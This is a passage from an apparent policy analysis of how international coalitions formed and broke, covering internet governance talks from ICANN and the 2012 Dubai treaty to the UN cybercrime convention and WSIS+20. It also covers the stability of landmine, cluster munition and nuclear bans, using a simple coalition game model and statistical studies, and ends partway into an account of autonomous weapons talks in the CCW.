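No single body runs the internet. Companies own most of the cables and data centres, and volunteer engineers write the technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find one another. Governments take part but rarely decide alone. Supporters call this the multistakeholder model because governments, companies, engineers and civil society all have a role in governing the internet.

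The rival view is that governments should decide through the UN or its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), much as they already divide up radio frequencies. Russia and China hold this view most firmly. It also appeals to many developing countries, some of which see the multistakeholder model as a form of Western dominance, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future*. A government can at least claim to speak for its population, while the firms and engineers in the multistakeholder bodies come mostly from rich countries. Defenders of the model answer that intergovernmental bodies are slow and short of technical knowledge, and that giving them control would help the governments that censor most.

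Western countries have not always agreed about this either. In 2005 the US government's telecommunications office said it would "continue to provide oversight" of ICANN (NTIA 2005). The European Union wanted a new model of cooperation for names, addresses and root servers, the machines at the top of the naming system, according to a United Nations compilation of that year's positions. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, ended in a compromise. States agreed to create an Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting open to everyone that cannot take binding decisions, and promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments without settling what that meant. In 2012, almost the whole EU sided with the United States.

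### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how national telephone networks connect and charge one another. Of the 151 states that attended, 89 signed the new text, according to Pepper and Sharp of the network company Cisco. Another 55 did not, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and nearly all of the EU.

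Russia and China signed, as did most African and Arab states. But the division did not follow the blocs exactly. Armenia and Belarus, Russia's allies in the CSTO, did not sign, while Turkey, a NATO member, and South Korea did. Brazil signed but India did not.

Developing countries had practical reasons to sign. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) lists provisions on mobile roaming charges and access for people with disabilities, and a resolution to help landlocked and small island states get broadband. Some states also wanted the preamble to recognise member states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which mattered to countries under sanctions. Opponents objected that human rights belong to people, not governments, but the conference voted to include the phrase.

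The United States said it "cannot sign" the treaty. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* overstates what the treaty contained when it attributes the refusal to late wording that extended the treaty to the internet. The new articles on network security and bulk email were weakly worded, and the delegates had added a sentence excluding the content of communications. The internet itself appeared in a non-binding resolution attached to the text. But the American delegation worried about precedent, since a government could cite even a weak article on bulk email to justify filtering messages.

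The new treaty took effect in January 2015 for the states that had joined it, while the others stayed under the 1988 version. This legal split remains but has had little effect on the internet, because the states that declined to sign carried most of the traffic, as CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints* (2012) pointed out. Counting the 89 signatures as support for government control and the 55 refusals as support for the American position also overstates both. According to Khalil (2012), the conference chairman counted among the 55 some states that only wanted to consult at home first.

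### Brazil and India move

Brazil left the Dubai majority within a year. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, showed that the United States had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She responded by making an arrangement with the internet's technical organisations rather than pressing harder for UN control. Those organisations had their own reasons to want distance from Washington. In October 2013 ICANN and its sister bodies issued a statement in Montevideo calling for ICANN to become more international, and Brazil agreed to host a conference. The United States did not react officially until January 2014, according to CircleID (2014).

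In March 2014 the American government announced that it would give up its oversight of internet naming if no government-led body replaced it. The NETmundial conference met in São Paulo that April. Ministers, executives, engineers and activists had equal speaking time, and the final statement endorsed the multistakeholder approach. Russia and Cuba objected to the statement, and India declined to endorse it immediately. American oversight ended on 1 October 2016.

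Brazil thus got rid of an American privilege it resented, and the United States kept ICANN out of government control. This bargain has held up better than most on internet governance because the American concession was a single act that nobody has tried to undo. The war in Ukraine tested it when, on 28 February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's internet domains. Saalman, in *Developments in governance of cyberspace*, reports that ICANN refused in March, arguing that unilateral changes would destroy trust in the multistakeholder model. That argument would have been less convincing if ICANN had still been under American oversight.

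India's position is harder to classify. In 2011 it proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to oversee internet policy. It stayed out of the Dubai treaty in 2012 and withheld its endorsement in São Paulo in 2014. In June 2015 its communications minister announced that India supported the multistakeholder approach. But in December 2025 its delegate told the General Assembly that states should have the "primary role" in global decisions (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, 2025). India seems to judge each proposal by whether it would give India a seat in whichever body matters.

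### Cyber norms and the joint resolution of 2021

Russia and the United States have argued at the UN since 1998 about how states should behave when they hack one another. Russia, which first raised the subject, wants a binding treaty. The United States prefers to apply existing international law and add voluntary norms, mostly because it doubts that anyone could verify a treaty. From 2004 the UN assigned the issue to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, panels of 15 to 25 states that met in private and issued a report only if every member agreed.

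The 2015 panel agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not attack critical infrastructure that the public depends on or the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, and should not let others use their territory for attacks. *Back to Square One*, a commentary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, attributes part of this success to veiled language. The experts had avoided saying outright that a state may respond to a cyber operation with force in self-defence or with countermeasures, acts that would be unlawful if the other side had not broken the law first.

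The next panel broke up in June 2017 over legal terms that the 2015 report had left out. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), the proposed text would have named countermeasures, self-defence and international humanitarian law, and Cuba and reportedly Russia and China rejected it. Cuba's expert said that the text would legitimise cyber war. The Russian envoy, Andrei Krutskikh, argued that states first needed a reliable way to identify attackers. The American expert, Markoff, accused the objectors in *Explanation of Position* (2017) of believing that their states were "free to act" in cyberspace without limits. Krutskikh's argument about attribution is a good one, but CCDCOE notes that he also wanted to treat cyber attacks as armed attacks, which would have given states grounds for self-defence.

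In 2018 Russia and the United States took rival resolutions to the General Assembly. Russia proposed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join, and the United States proposed a new panel of 25. The two sides voted against each other's drafts, but the Assembly passed both, so many states must have voted for both. The Russian format had an obvious appeal for governments that had never had a seat on a panel. Both groups reached consensus, which many had not expected, the working group in March 2021 and the panel in May.

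In 2021, Russia and the United States submitted a joint draft resolution, whose title combined those of the two rival texts. Presidents Putin and Biden had met in Geneva that June, and *Importance of Russian-U.S. Resolution on Information Security* (2021), from the Moscow research institute PIR Center, treats the resolution as one of the first results of that meeting. The United States accepted a second open-ended working group, due to run until 2025, as the only UN forum on the subject, although it and about 50 other states had voted against that group a year earlier. It also accepted a sentence allowing for binding obligations in future "if appropriate". Russia reaffirmed the voluntary norms, including those that the American-sponsored panel had worked on.

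Another 53 states co-sponsored the resolution, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia. Neither China nor Russia's CSTO allies had done so when PIR Center published its account. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the text without a vote on 3 November 2021, and Russia's Mission to the UN (2021) called the decision historic. *Cyber Security at UNGA's First Committee 2021* (2021), by the Swiss-based organisation ICT4Peace, called it "an appearance of harmony" and noted that the two governments had left out any role for companies or civil society in the new group. The two governments had not resolved their wider dispute, but they had stopped running two forums.

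Cooperation outside the UN also improved briefly. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of ransomware gangs at American request. Some observers thought Moscow was trying to soften the American response to its coming invasion of Ukraine.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and exactly a year after the joint resolution, the same committee was again voting on rival texts. This time China and all five of Russia's CSTO allies were among the sponsors of Russia's draft, according to the committee's report (UN General Assembly). It passed by 112 votes to 52, with 10 abstentions. A French draft proposing a permanent "programme of action" to carry out the existing norms passed by 157 to 6, with 14 abstentions, according to Meyer's *Cyber Security at the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2022). But at least 76 of the UN's 193 members must have voted for both drafts, and Malaysia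 said it would have preferred a single one.

France had been working with states beyond its usual allies. It first proposed the programme of action in October 2020 with Egypt, 38 other states and the EU, according to *Building Cyber Peace While Preparing for Cyber War*.

The 2021 bargain therefore lasted about a year as an alignment between governments, but the forum it endorsed survived. The working group met eleven times under Burhan Gafoor, a Singaporean ambassador, who asked states to adopt a progress report each year so that the final text would contain few surprises. On 11 July 2025 they agreed by consensus to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes it as led by states, with a yearly plenary, one working group on security challenges and another on helping poorer countries build their defences. The agreement gave Russia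 a forum in which governments are in charge and decisions need consensus, while France and its partners got a permanent body with a mandate to carry out the norms of 2015.

Companies and campaigners got less. In 2022 Russia blocked 27 non-governmental organisations from the working group's meetings, including a group representing 150 technology companies. Saalman thinks the help such companies gave Ukraine contributed to Russian and Chinese objections. Canada and Chile proposed, in a paper that 42 states co-sponsored, that objections be public and in writing and that a majority vote settle disputes. The final rules require the objecting state only to inform the chair, who may then consult for up to three months, and the state need not give its reasons.

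Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* (2026) reports that the Global Mechanism's first organisational session, in March 2026, closed without agreement on an agenda or on who should run the working groups. At the first substantive session, on 20–24 July, Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The norms have lasted much better on paper than in practice, as states still plant malware in one another's power grids and water systems.

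### The cybercrime convention

Police who investigate online crime often need evidence held in another country. The main treaty for obtaining it was the Budapest Convention of 2001, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. Russia never joined, mainly because it objected to a clause that can let foreign investigators obtain data without asking the government of the country where it is stored. In December 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a UN treaty instead. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, and the United States and the EU opposed the move. A former White House negotiator called the outcome an "embarrassing and stunning defeat" in an article carried by New Kontinent.

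Western governments then chose to take part in the talks and limit the damage, whereas the nuclear powers had boycotted the talks on a nuclear ban. The first fight was over procedure. Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, reports that in 2021 Russia wanted the talks held in New York under majority voting, while the United States offered a rival plan. The final rules called for consensus where possible and a two-thirds vote otherwise, so Russia could not outvote its opponents with a simple majority.

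Russia's first draft included offences such as extremism, which governments can use against critics. The final treaty focuses on hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material, and takes much of its language from the Budapest Convention. It also lets a state refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Iran tried to remove human rights safeguards at the last session but failed. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

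By then many Western governments had their own reasons to accept the treaty. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* singles out the sharing of electronic evidence for serious crimes, which dozens of countries outside the Budapest system could now offer. Western prosecutors wanted that evidence, whatever their foreign ministries thought of the treaty's origins. Developing countries had worked on the text for years and wanted the training help that came with it, and a Western boycott would have left Russia to lead them.

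Seventy-one states and the EU signed the convention in Hanoi on 25–26 October 2025, according to the United Nations. The signatories included Russia and many EU members. VOV's *Vietnam taking on leading role in shaping global agendas* (2025) lists 21 signatories from Africa, 19 from Asia and the Pacific and 12 from Latin America. The United States did not sign and told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

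Dawn's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups* (2025) called the opponents "an unlikely band of tech companies and rights groups". The two groups usually disagree about privacy, since many of the companies earn their money from personal data, but their interests matched on this treaty. It allows states to request evidence on any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism or homosexuality that severely. The companies hold the data, so they would receive the orders, some of them secret. Security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws, feared prosecution.

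The critics are right that the safeguards depend heavily on each country's own law. The governments reply that a state can refuse a dangerous request. That is reasonable for Germany, but it does little for a dissident whose data is held in a country friendly to the one asking. The companies and rights groups had been allies of the Western governments in Dubai, but those alliances had rested on a shared dislike of UN control, which gave the governments no reason to turn down evidence that their own police could use.

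### The World Summit review, 2025

The United States was the least predictable government in the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. In March 2025 its delegate dismissed the UN's development goals as "soft global governance" (quoted in Rosas, 2025, *Data point*), and in April it voted against the resolution that prepared the review. The review covered the Internet Governance Forum and the multistakeholder model, both of which Washington had defended since 2005.

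CircleID's *WSIS+20*, by former ICANN board member Wolfgang Kleinwächter, describes the last days of the negotiations. By 11 December delegates had put brackets, which mark disagreement, around most of the draft's 127 paragraphs. The Albanian and Kenyan ambassadors running the talks circulated a new version, to be adopted if nobody objected. Several governments objected, and the United States said it could not support the document and might call for a vote. Leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the forum. The president of the General Assembly put together a final compromise overnight, and on 17 December the Assembly adopted it by consensus. The American delegate, speaking last, rejected much of the text but did not ask for a vote.

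Statements in Digital Watch, CircleID and Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) show that the opposing groups of states differed from subject to subject. The Group of 77 (G77), a large caucus of developing countries, usually speaks together with China.

| Subject | Wanted more | Wanted less | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for digital development | G77 and China | United States, EU, Britain | An ITU task force, reporting in 2027 |
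| A separate track for governments in the forum | Russia, some developing countries | EU and other supporters of the forum | A dialogue among governments that everyone may attend |
| Criticism of unilateral sanctions | G77 and China | United States, Ukraine | Diluted wording that both sides criticised |
| Action on disinformation | G77 and China | United States, Argentina | General wording |
| Human rights | Some G77 states, campaigners | Iran, other G77 states | Roughly the wording of earlier texts |

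On gender, the United States was on the same side as Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, though for different reasons. It called the subject divisive, while Saudi Arabia argued that sexual violence and reproductive health fell outside the summit's scope.

The most solid result was the UN General Assembly's decision to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Nobody opposed it. The UN secretariat estimated that the decisions on the forum would cost about $1.4 million extra, including six posts, and warned that even this depended on having the cash. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, the Internet Society welcomed the text as a victory for the multistakeholder model, although governments had kept companies and campaigners out of the room during the final negotiations. The G77 and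 China complained that the text gave governments no larger role in running the internet, as CircleID reports.

### Why the alignments are loose

Alignments on internet governance can change quickly because governments can abandon them without giving formal notice, which a state must do to leave the landmine ban. Russia and the United States agreed to support one joint resolution in one year, and either could propose a different text the next autumn. Their political bargain lapsed in 2022. No treaty body monitors the eleven norms of 2015, so a government can ignore them while still voting for them. The United States changed its attitude to the World Summit process within months of a change of president, without withdrawing from anything.

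Alignments are also looser because negotiations cover many subjects. A government that cares about several of them will side with different partners on each, and can concede on one to gain on another. The G77 dropped its demand for a new fund and accepted a task force, in a package that also contained the forum it supported. Such trades make agreement easier to reach, but each agreement holds only until a subject becomes more important to one of the governments, as surveillance did for Brazil in 2013 and evidence did for many European governments in Hanoi.

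Companies are the other difficulty, because governments don't own most of what they negotiate over. A defence ministry can destroy its own mines, but a majority at the ITU could not force traffic through networks owned by firms in states that refused to sign. Companies can also push their own governments to pull back, as American companies probably helped to do in December 2025. They don't reliably stay in one camp either. They supported the American government in Dubai, joined rights groups against the cybercrime treaty, and in 2022 several became close partners of a country at war.

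One advantage of loose arrangements has been that quarrels seldom destroy them. The open-ended working group kept meeting throughout the war in Ukraine, and the Internet Governance Forum has outlasted every attempt to replace it with a council of governments. Governments could stay in both because neither required much of them.

The cybercrime convention is the main exception, since it will have members, obligations and a conference to review how members meet those obligations. If it enters into force, states that voted on opposite sides in 2019 will ask one another for evidence. The number of requests they refuse will be a better measure of their cooperation than the number of states that join.

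## What held the coalitions together, and what broke them?

Since the first of the three weapons bans opened for signature in 1997, only five states have withdrawn from any of them, all near Russia and all between March 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania left two of the treaties, bringing the total to six withdrawals. The Russian–American bargain on cyber norms, which had no legal force, broke down within about a year.

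| | Landmine ban | Cluster munition ban | Nuclear ban | UN cyber bargain of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to members | Small for most, large for states at war or with a hostile neighbour | Loss of stocks that several NATO members owned | Small for most, but an umbrella state would lose its protection | Very small, since the norms are voluntary |
| Private benefits | Clearance aid, reputation | Reputation, legal cover for fighting beside the United States | Reputation; a fund for test victims is still only a plan | A single UN forum and a say in its agenda |
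| Forum and voting rule | Standalone process, two-thirds vote as a fallback | Standalone process, two-thirds vote as a fallback | UN conference, adopted by vote | UN committee and a consensus working group |
| Campaigners | Sat in some delegations, criticised governments by name | Influenced the definition, lost on Article 21 | Recruited states, lobbied parliaments | Russia kept many of them out |
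| Patron pressure | The United States sought exceptions | Allies argued for American interests | The United States urged allies to vote no and members to withdraw | The two powers were themselves the parties |
| Exit rule | Six months' notice, no exit during a war | Six months' notice, no exit during a war | Twelve months' notice, no exit during a war | None needed |
| Shock | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | The invasion, then American supplies to Ukraine | The invasion | The invasion |
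| Result | Five members left, Ukraine "suspended" | One member left | No member left, some observers stopped coming | Rival texts again in 2022, but the forum survived |

The forum and the campaigners explain how the weapons bans came about better than they explain why some lost members. Erickson argues in *Changing History?* that the landmine coalition's diplomatic methods later made it easier to reach the treaties on cluster munitions and the arms trade. But the landmine and cluster munition bans had very similar methods and exit rules, and the landmine ban lost five members while the cluster munition ban lost one. The main difference is that Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had joined only the landmine ban.

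### A model of agreements that enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a state keep a treaty it wants to leave. Economists therefore ask which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that every member does better by staying than by leaving.

The usual test of a coalition's stability comes from a 1983 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels. A group is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this kind of reasoning to treaties on shared resources and concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

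A simple version shows why. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each can either act (say, by cutting pollution) or not. A state that acts gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b* = 1, and loses *c* = 2.5. A state that acts alone gains 1 and loses 2.5, so no state acts alone. If *k* states act together, each of them nets *k* − 2.5, while each outsider gains *k*.

| Number acting | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
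|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

The stable coalition has three members. None of them leaves, because the other two would then each lose 0.5 and leave too, and the first to leave would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth state stays out because it would get 1.5 by joining and 3 by not joining. A coalition of all ten fails for the same reason, since each member would get 7.5 by staying and 9 by leaving while the others carried on. In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*, which here is 2.5.

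If three states act, the total gain across all ten is 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten act. A larger coalition is stable only when acting costs nearly as much as it yields. If *c* were 9.5, no state would break even unless all ten acted. All ten would act, but their total gain would be only 5. This is why Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, can find that three countries are "too many" for some problems while 200 are a small number for others. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus about small coalitions came from worked examples with particular formulas, which they try to do without. The numbers here are also only an example.

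If the cost rises to 3.5 for one of the three members, perhaps because a neighbour has become dangerous, that member would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by staying, so it leaves. The other two would then lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop as well and the agreement ends.

There are two ways to solve this. One of the seven outsiders could take the empty place, which would raise its own payoff from 0 to 0.5, though each would prefer that another did it. Or the two remaining members could pay the third to stay. If each gave it 0.25, the third would break even and the other two would keep 0.25 each. A patron can instead weaken the coalition by lowering the payoff of membership for a state that depends on the patron, which in the model has the same effect as a new threat.

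### Why the landmine treaty did not collapse

If the landmine treaty worked like this, the five exits should have set off many more. Instead the other members stayed, and Lebanon joined.

The model wrongly assumes that each member acts only because enough others do. For most members of the landmine ban, giving up mines was a small sacrifice, and membership brought clearance aid and a good reputation that outsiders did not get, or got less reliably. The public benefit of a mine-free world is the only motive in the model, but it was only part of their reason for joining.

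If every member in the example also gets a private benefit of 2 that it loses by leaving, each of the ten states gets 10 + 2 − 2.5 = 9.5 inside the treaty and 9 outside it, so all ten join. If one member's cost then rises to 3.5, it gets 8.5 by staying and 9 by leaving, so it leaves. The remaining nine each get 8.5 inside and 8 outside, so they stay. Each would stay however many others left, because it gains 3 from its own membership at a cost of 2.5.

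This also suggests why nobody could win the five states back with aid. The aid that keeps members in the landmine treaty is money and expertise for clearing mines, which Angola and Cambodia need and Finland does not. Only help with defence would have mattered to Finland, and it left even though it already had NATO's guarantee.

Estonia fits the original model better than the amended one, because it left partly out of solidarity with its neighbours, so its membership depended on what they did. The cyber bargain fits the original model even better, because two powers had agreed to support one text and neither gained much from supporting it alone.

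### The selection argument

The amended model explains why the treaty lasted, but if most members would have given up mines for their own reasons, their staying in is not much of an achievement.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general version of this argument in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering scholars, chiefly Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. The Chayeses inferred that enforcement matters little and that most breaches come from unclear texts or a lack of money and skill.

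Downs and colleagues replied that this evidence has a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose ones they can keep easily. They argued for looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. In the example, a state whose cost is below 1 would act with no treaty at all, so it can comply without changing its behavior. The deeper the treaty, the more a member gains by cheating, and the more enforcement the others need. High compliance without enforcement may therefore show only that states avoided deep commitments.

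The weapons bans strongly support this argument. Most members of the landmine ban had no mine problem, and the nuclear ban's members have no nuclear weapons. Rodriguez (2019), in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, asks whether states that break the nuclear ban's rules will ever join, and whether joining will stop supporters from breaking them later. So far no nuclear-armed state has joined, and the compliance of members that never wanted the weapon doesn't show whether joining restrains states.

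One reply is statistical. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad mostly complied, and argued that the commitment itself was the reason. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that the rule had mainly screened out governments unlikely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar governments that had and had not accepted the rule, and still found an effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried in 2016 to correct for which states choose to join the NPT, and found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. These corrections work only for differences between states that researchers can measure or model, and a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

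Another reply to Downs and colleagues is that the exits suggest the treaty was constraining its members. Finland plans to replace the anti-personnel mines it destroyed under the treaty, and it would be odd to rearm on this scale so soon after leaving if the treaty had not been holding it back. But the exits also support Downs and colleagues. The five states joined when the commitment was shallow for them, and they left because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it deep and there was no penalty for leaving. Depth is better understood as changing over a treaty's life than as fixed by its text.

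Angola and Mozambique are better evidence against the selection argument. Both were heavily mined, and Angola was still laying mines when it signed, so their commitments were demanding from the start. Both stayed in the treaty without any enforcement, though they received a good deal of aid.

### Who joined, who voted and who stayed out

Several political scientists have looked for patterns across all states. The most detailed study of the nuclear ban, Mathy's *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (2023), covers 197 states, 68 of which had ratified the treaty by February 2023. Mathy first used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, and then logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of ratifying.

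States usually committed to the nuclear ban when most of their regional neighbours had signed, they already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and they neither had nuclear weapons nor relied on an ally's. This combination covered 83 states and had a consistency score of 0.85, where 1 would mean that states meeting all three conditions always committed. The 13 exceptions included Argentina and Singapore. In Argentina's case, the head of ICAN at the time blamed American pressure. Singapore lets American forces use its naval bases and wanted the treaty to leave decisions on the transit of nuclear weapons to each state.

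Of the 44 states that had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's, only Kazakhstan had ratified, and the consistency score for staying out was 0.98. Mathy found no sign that having a local partner organisation of ICAN made a state more likely to ratify. This is weaker evidence against the campaigners' influence than it sounds, because well over 400 of ICAN's 650 partners were in the United States or allied countries, where ratification was hardest to win.

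The regional result also needs some caution, because neighbours often share a history and a security situation and might join together without influencing one another. Ritchie and Kmentt (2021), in *Universalising the TPNW*, treat the influence as real enough to plan around and recommend different strategies for different regions. Kmentt is an Austrian ambassador and one of the treaty's main architects. If neighbours do draw one another in, they can presumably also draw one another out, as the Baltic states may have done by giving notice of withdrawal on the same day.

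Members of the nuclear ban treaty also disagree about what it is for. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* uses a program called Wordfish to place speakers on a scale by their choice of words in 130 statements from the treaty's first two meetings. Delegations at one end spoke of Russia, verification and the NPT. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, all observers, were furthest in this direction, with Austria and Ireland some way behind. At the other end, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela spoke of the planet's survival and historical harm. In a regression on the 2022 statements, states in the Latin American or African nuclear-weapon-free zone were clearly closer to this second end, while how often a state voted with the United States made no significant difference.

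Ties to Washington may still matter, because the researchers could only study states that came to the meetings, and most American allies did not.

*External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse 2022) examines the wider question of which states support arms control at all. Risse coded 1,178 post-Cold War UN General Assembly resolutions by whether they strengthened or weakened arms control, then compared the votes of about 170 countries. The regressions control for other country characteristics, such as wealth and region. A coefficient of 0.005 means that a country moves one step, for example from yes to abstention, on about one resolution in a hundred. Because most resolutions pass by large majorities, that is enough to move a country five or six places in the ranking.

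| Factor | Coefficient | Steps per 100 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Having nuclear weapons | −0.057 | about 11 against |
| Belonging to NATO | −0.012 | about 2 against |
| Rivalry with any state | −0.001 | no significant effect |
| Rivalry with a major power, for a lesser power | −0.010 | 2 against |
| Democracy, lowest to highest score, all weapons | +0.010 | 2 in favour |
| Democracy, lowest to highest score, conventional weapons | +0.039 | about 8 in favour |
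| Being in a civil war, conventional weapons | +0.008 | between 1 and 2 in favour |

Threats in general did not turn governments against arms control, contrary to what many scholars had assumed. Risse thinks this is because a treaty limits the rival as well as the threatened state, and the two effects cancel out. The exception is a lesser power facing a major one, because it can expect the major power to bend the rules in its own favour or escape them. The five states that left the landmine ban were an extreme case, since their rival had never joined it.

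Civil war has the opposite effect, which fits the mined countries. Risse read 446 speeches on conventional weapons by governments fighting civil wars. In 122 of them the government referred to its own war, and of those, 116 mentioned benefits of arms control, such as keeping weapons from rebels, while 29 mentioned costs. The explanation is less settled than the result. In the dissertation, Risse argued that the agreements restrict governments more than rebels but still limit the damage of war. In the published version, *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control* (2025), Risse argues that governments design the measures to restrict mainly rebels.

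Ratifying a treaty demands more of a state than voting for it, and many states vote for treaties they never join. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas 2023) analysed how long states took to ratify the CCW and the landmine and cluster munition bans, including states that never did. Democracies and states whose neighbours had ratified were more likely to join, while insecurity prevented or delayed ratification. Karlas's *Multilateral arms control*, which covered eight treaties and 205 states from 1963 to 2018, also found that democracy and the behaviour of a state's peers mattered, and that the pattern changed when a state owned the weapon or faced a threat.

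Democracies do not always support arms control, though. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, a later study by Risse found that they support conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but support nuclear arms control only when democracies lead. Most of the umbrella states are democracies, which probably explains part of this.

The wording of a treaty seems to matter less than one might expect for whether its signatories ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements to look for what separates those that states sign and ratify from those they only sign. About a quarter of the signatories to the nuclear ban treaty and to the Arms Trade Treaty had not ratified. The gap between signing and ratifying was not significantly related to the number of verification measures or the presence of a dispute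 procedure. The team suspects that domestic politics explains the gap, but bases this on case studies and earlier research. It did the work in a two-day research sprint.

### Which causes of fracture have the best evidence?

Of the possible reasons coalitions broke, a new military threat from a major power has the strongest evidence. Six NATO members that border Russia had joined the landmine ban, and five of them left it. No other member left, although Ukraine tried to suspend its membership. The five governments gave the threat as their reason, and the statistics on lesser powers also support this explanation. The main weakness is that this evidence comes from one war in one region, and the five governments consulted one another, so they aren't five independent cases. Norway, the sixth, stayed, so a threat is not always enough.

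The evidence for a patron's veto is nearly as strong, but it concerns joining rather than leaving. Almost no state under the American nuclear umbrella has joined the nuclear ban, although most of NATO joined the other two treaties. Many of these allies may have stayed out because they wanted the protection, even without American pressure. Pressure has not made any member leave, so a patron mostly limits how large a coalition can grow.

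There is weaker evidence that changes of government break coalitions, and they matter mainly where a state has no legal commitment. American policy on landmines has swung from one administration to the next, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the United States was abandoning the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. But Norway's turn against the nuclear ban outlasted the government that began it, and the exits from the landmine ban had cross-party support. No state has left any of the three weapons bans mainly because a new party took office.

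A bargain that no longer benefits a member is the hardest cause to test, because the economists' model explains every departure that way. It is useful as a separate explanation only where there was no new threat, patron or government. The clearest case is Brazil's move away from the Dubai majority after the Snowden leaks, though Brazil was changing sides in a loose alignment, not leaving a treaty. Falling aid for mine clearance may soon provide a better test. If money keeps the mined countries in the landmine ban, those that donors neglect should start to miss their reports and deadlines and eventually leave, though none has left so far.

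## Did the landmine approach carry over to autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which is roughly the definition in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A landmine arguably meets this definition, since nobody decides who will step on it. Governments today argue mostly about drones whose software can recognise a vehicle or a person. Armies want them partly because they can finish an attack even if an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) names Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran among the places where their use is growing.

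Veterans of the landmine campaign have tried to repeat it. In 2013 they helped set up Stop Killer Robots, a network of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty, and Jody Williams became one of its best-known voices. The ICRC called for new binding rules in 2021. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC have won over most of the world's governments, but no government has yet taken the negotiations out of the forum that requires consensus.

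### Thirteen years in the CCW

That forum is the CCW, where talks on landmines and cluster munitions had also disappointed supporters of a ban. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the autonomous weapons talks to 2013, when members agreed to hold informal meetings of experts. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, took over in 2017.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply in full to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for using them, and that governments should check new weapons for legality and protect them from hackers and terrorists. The principles are not binding, and states had already accepted most of them.

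The main idea for going further is a two-tier approach that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. The ICRC's version would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed a version with a narrower ban, covering only weapons that operate entirely outside human control.

In 2023 the members told the experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a document from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The mandate let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same text, and required them to work by consensus.

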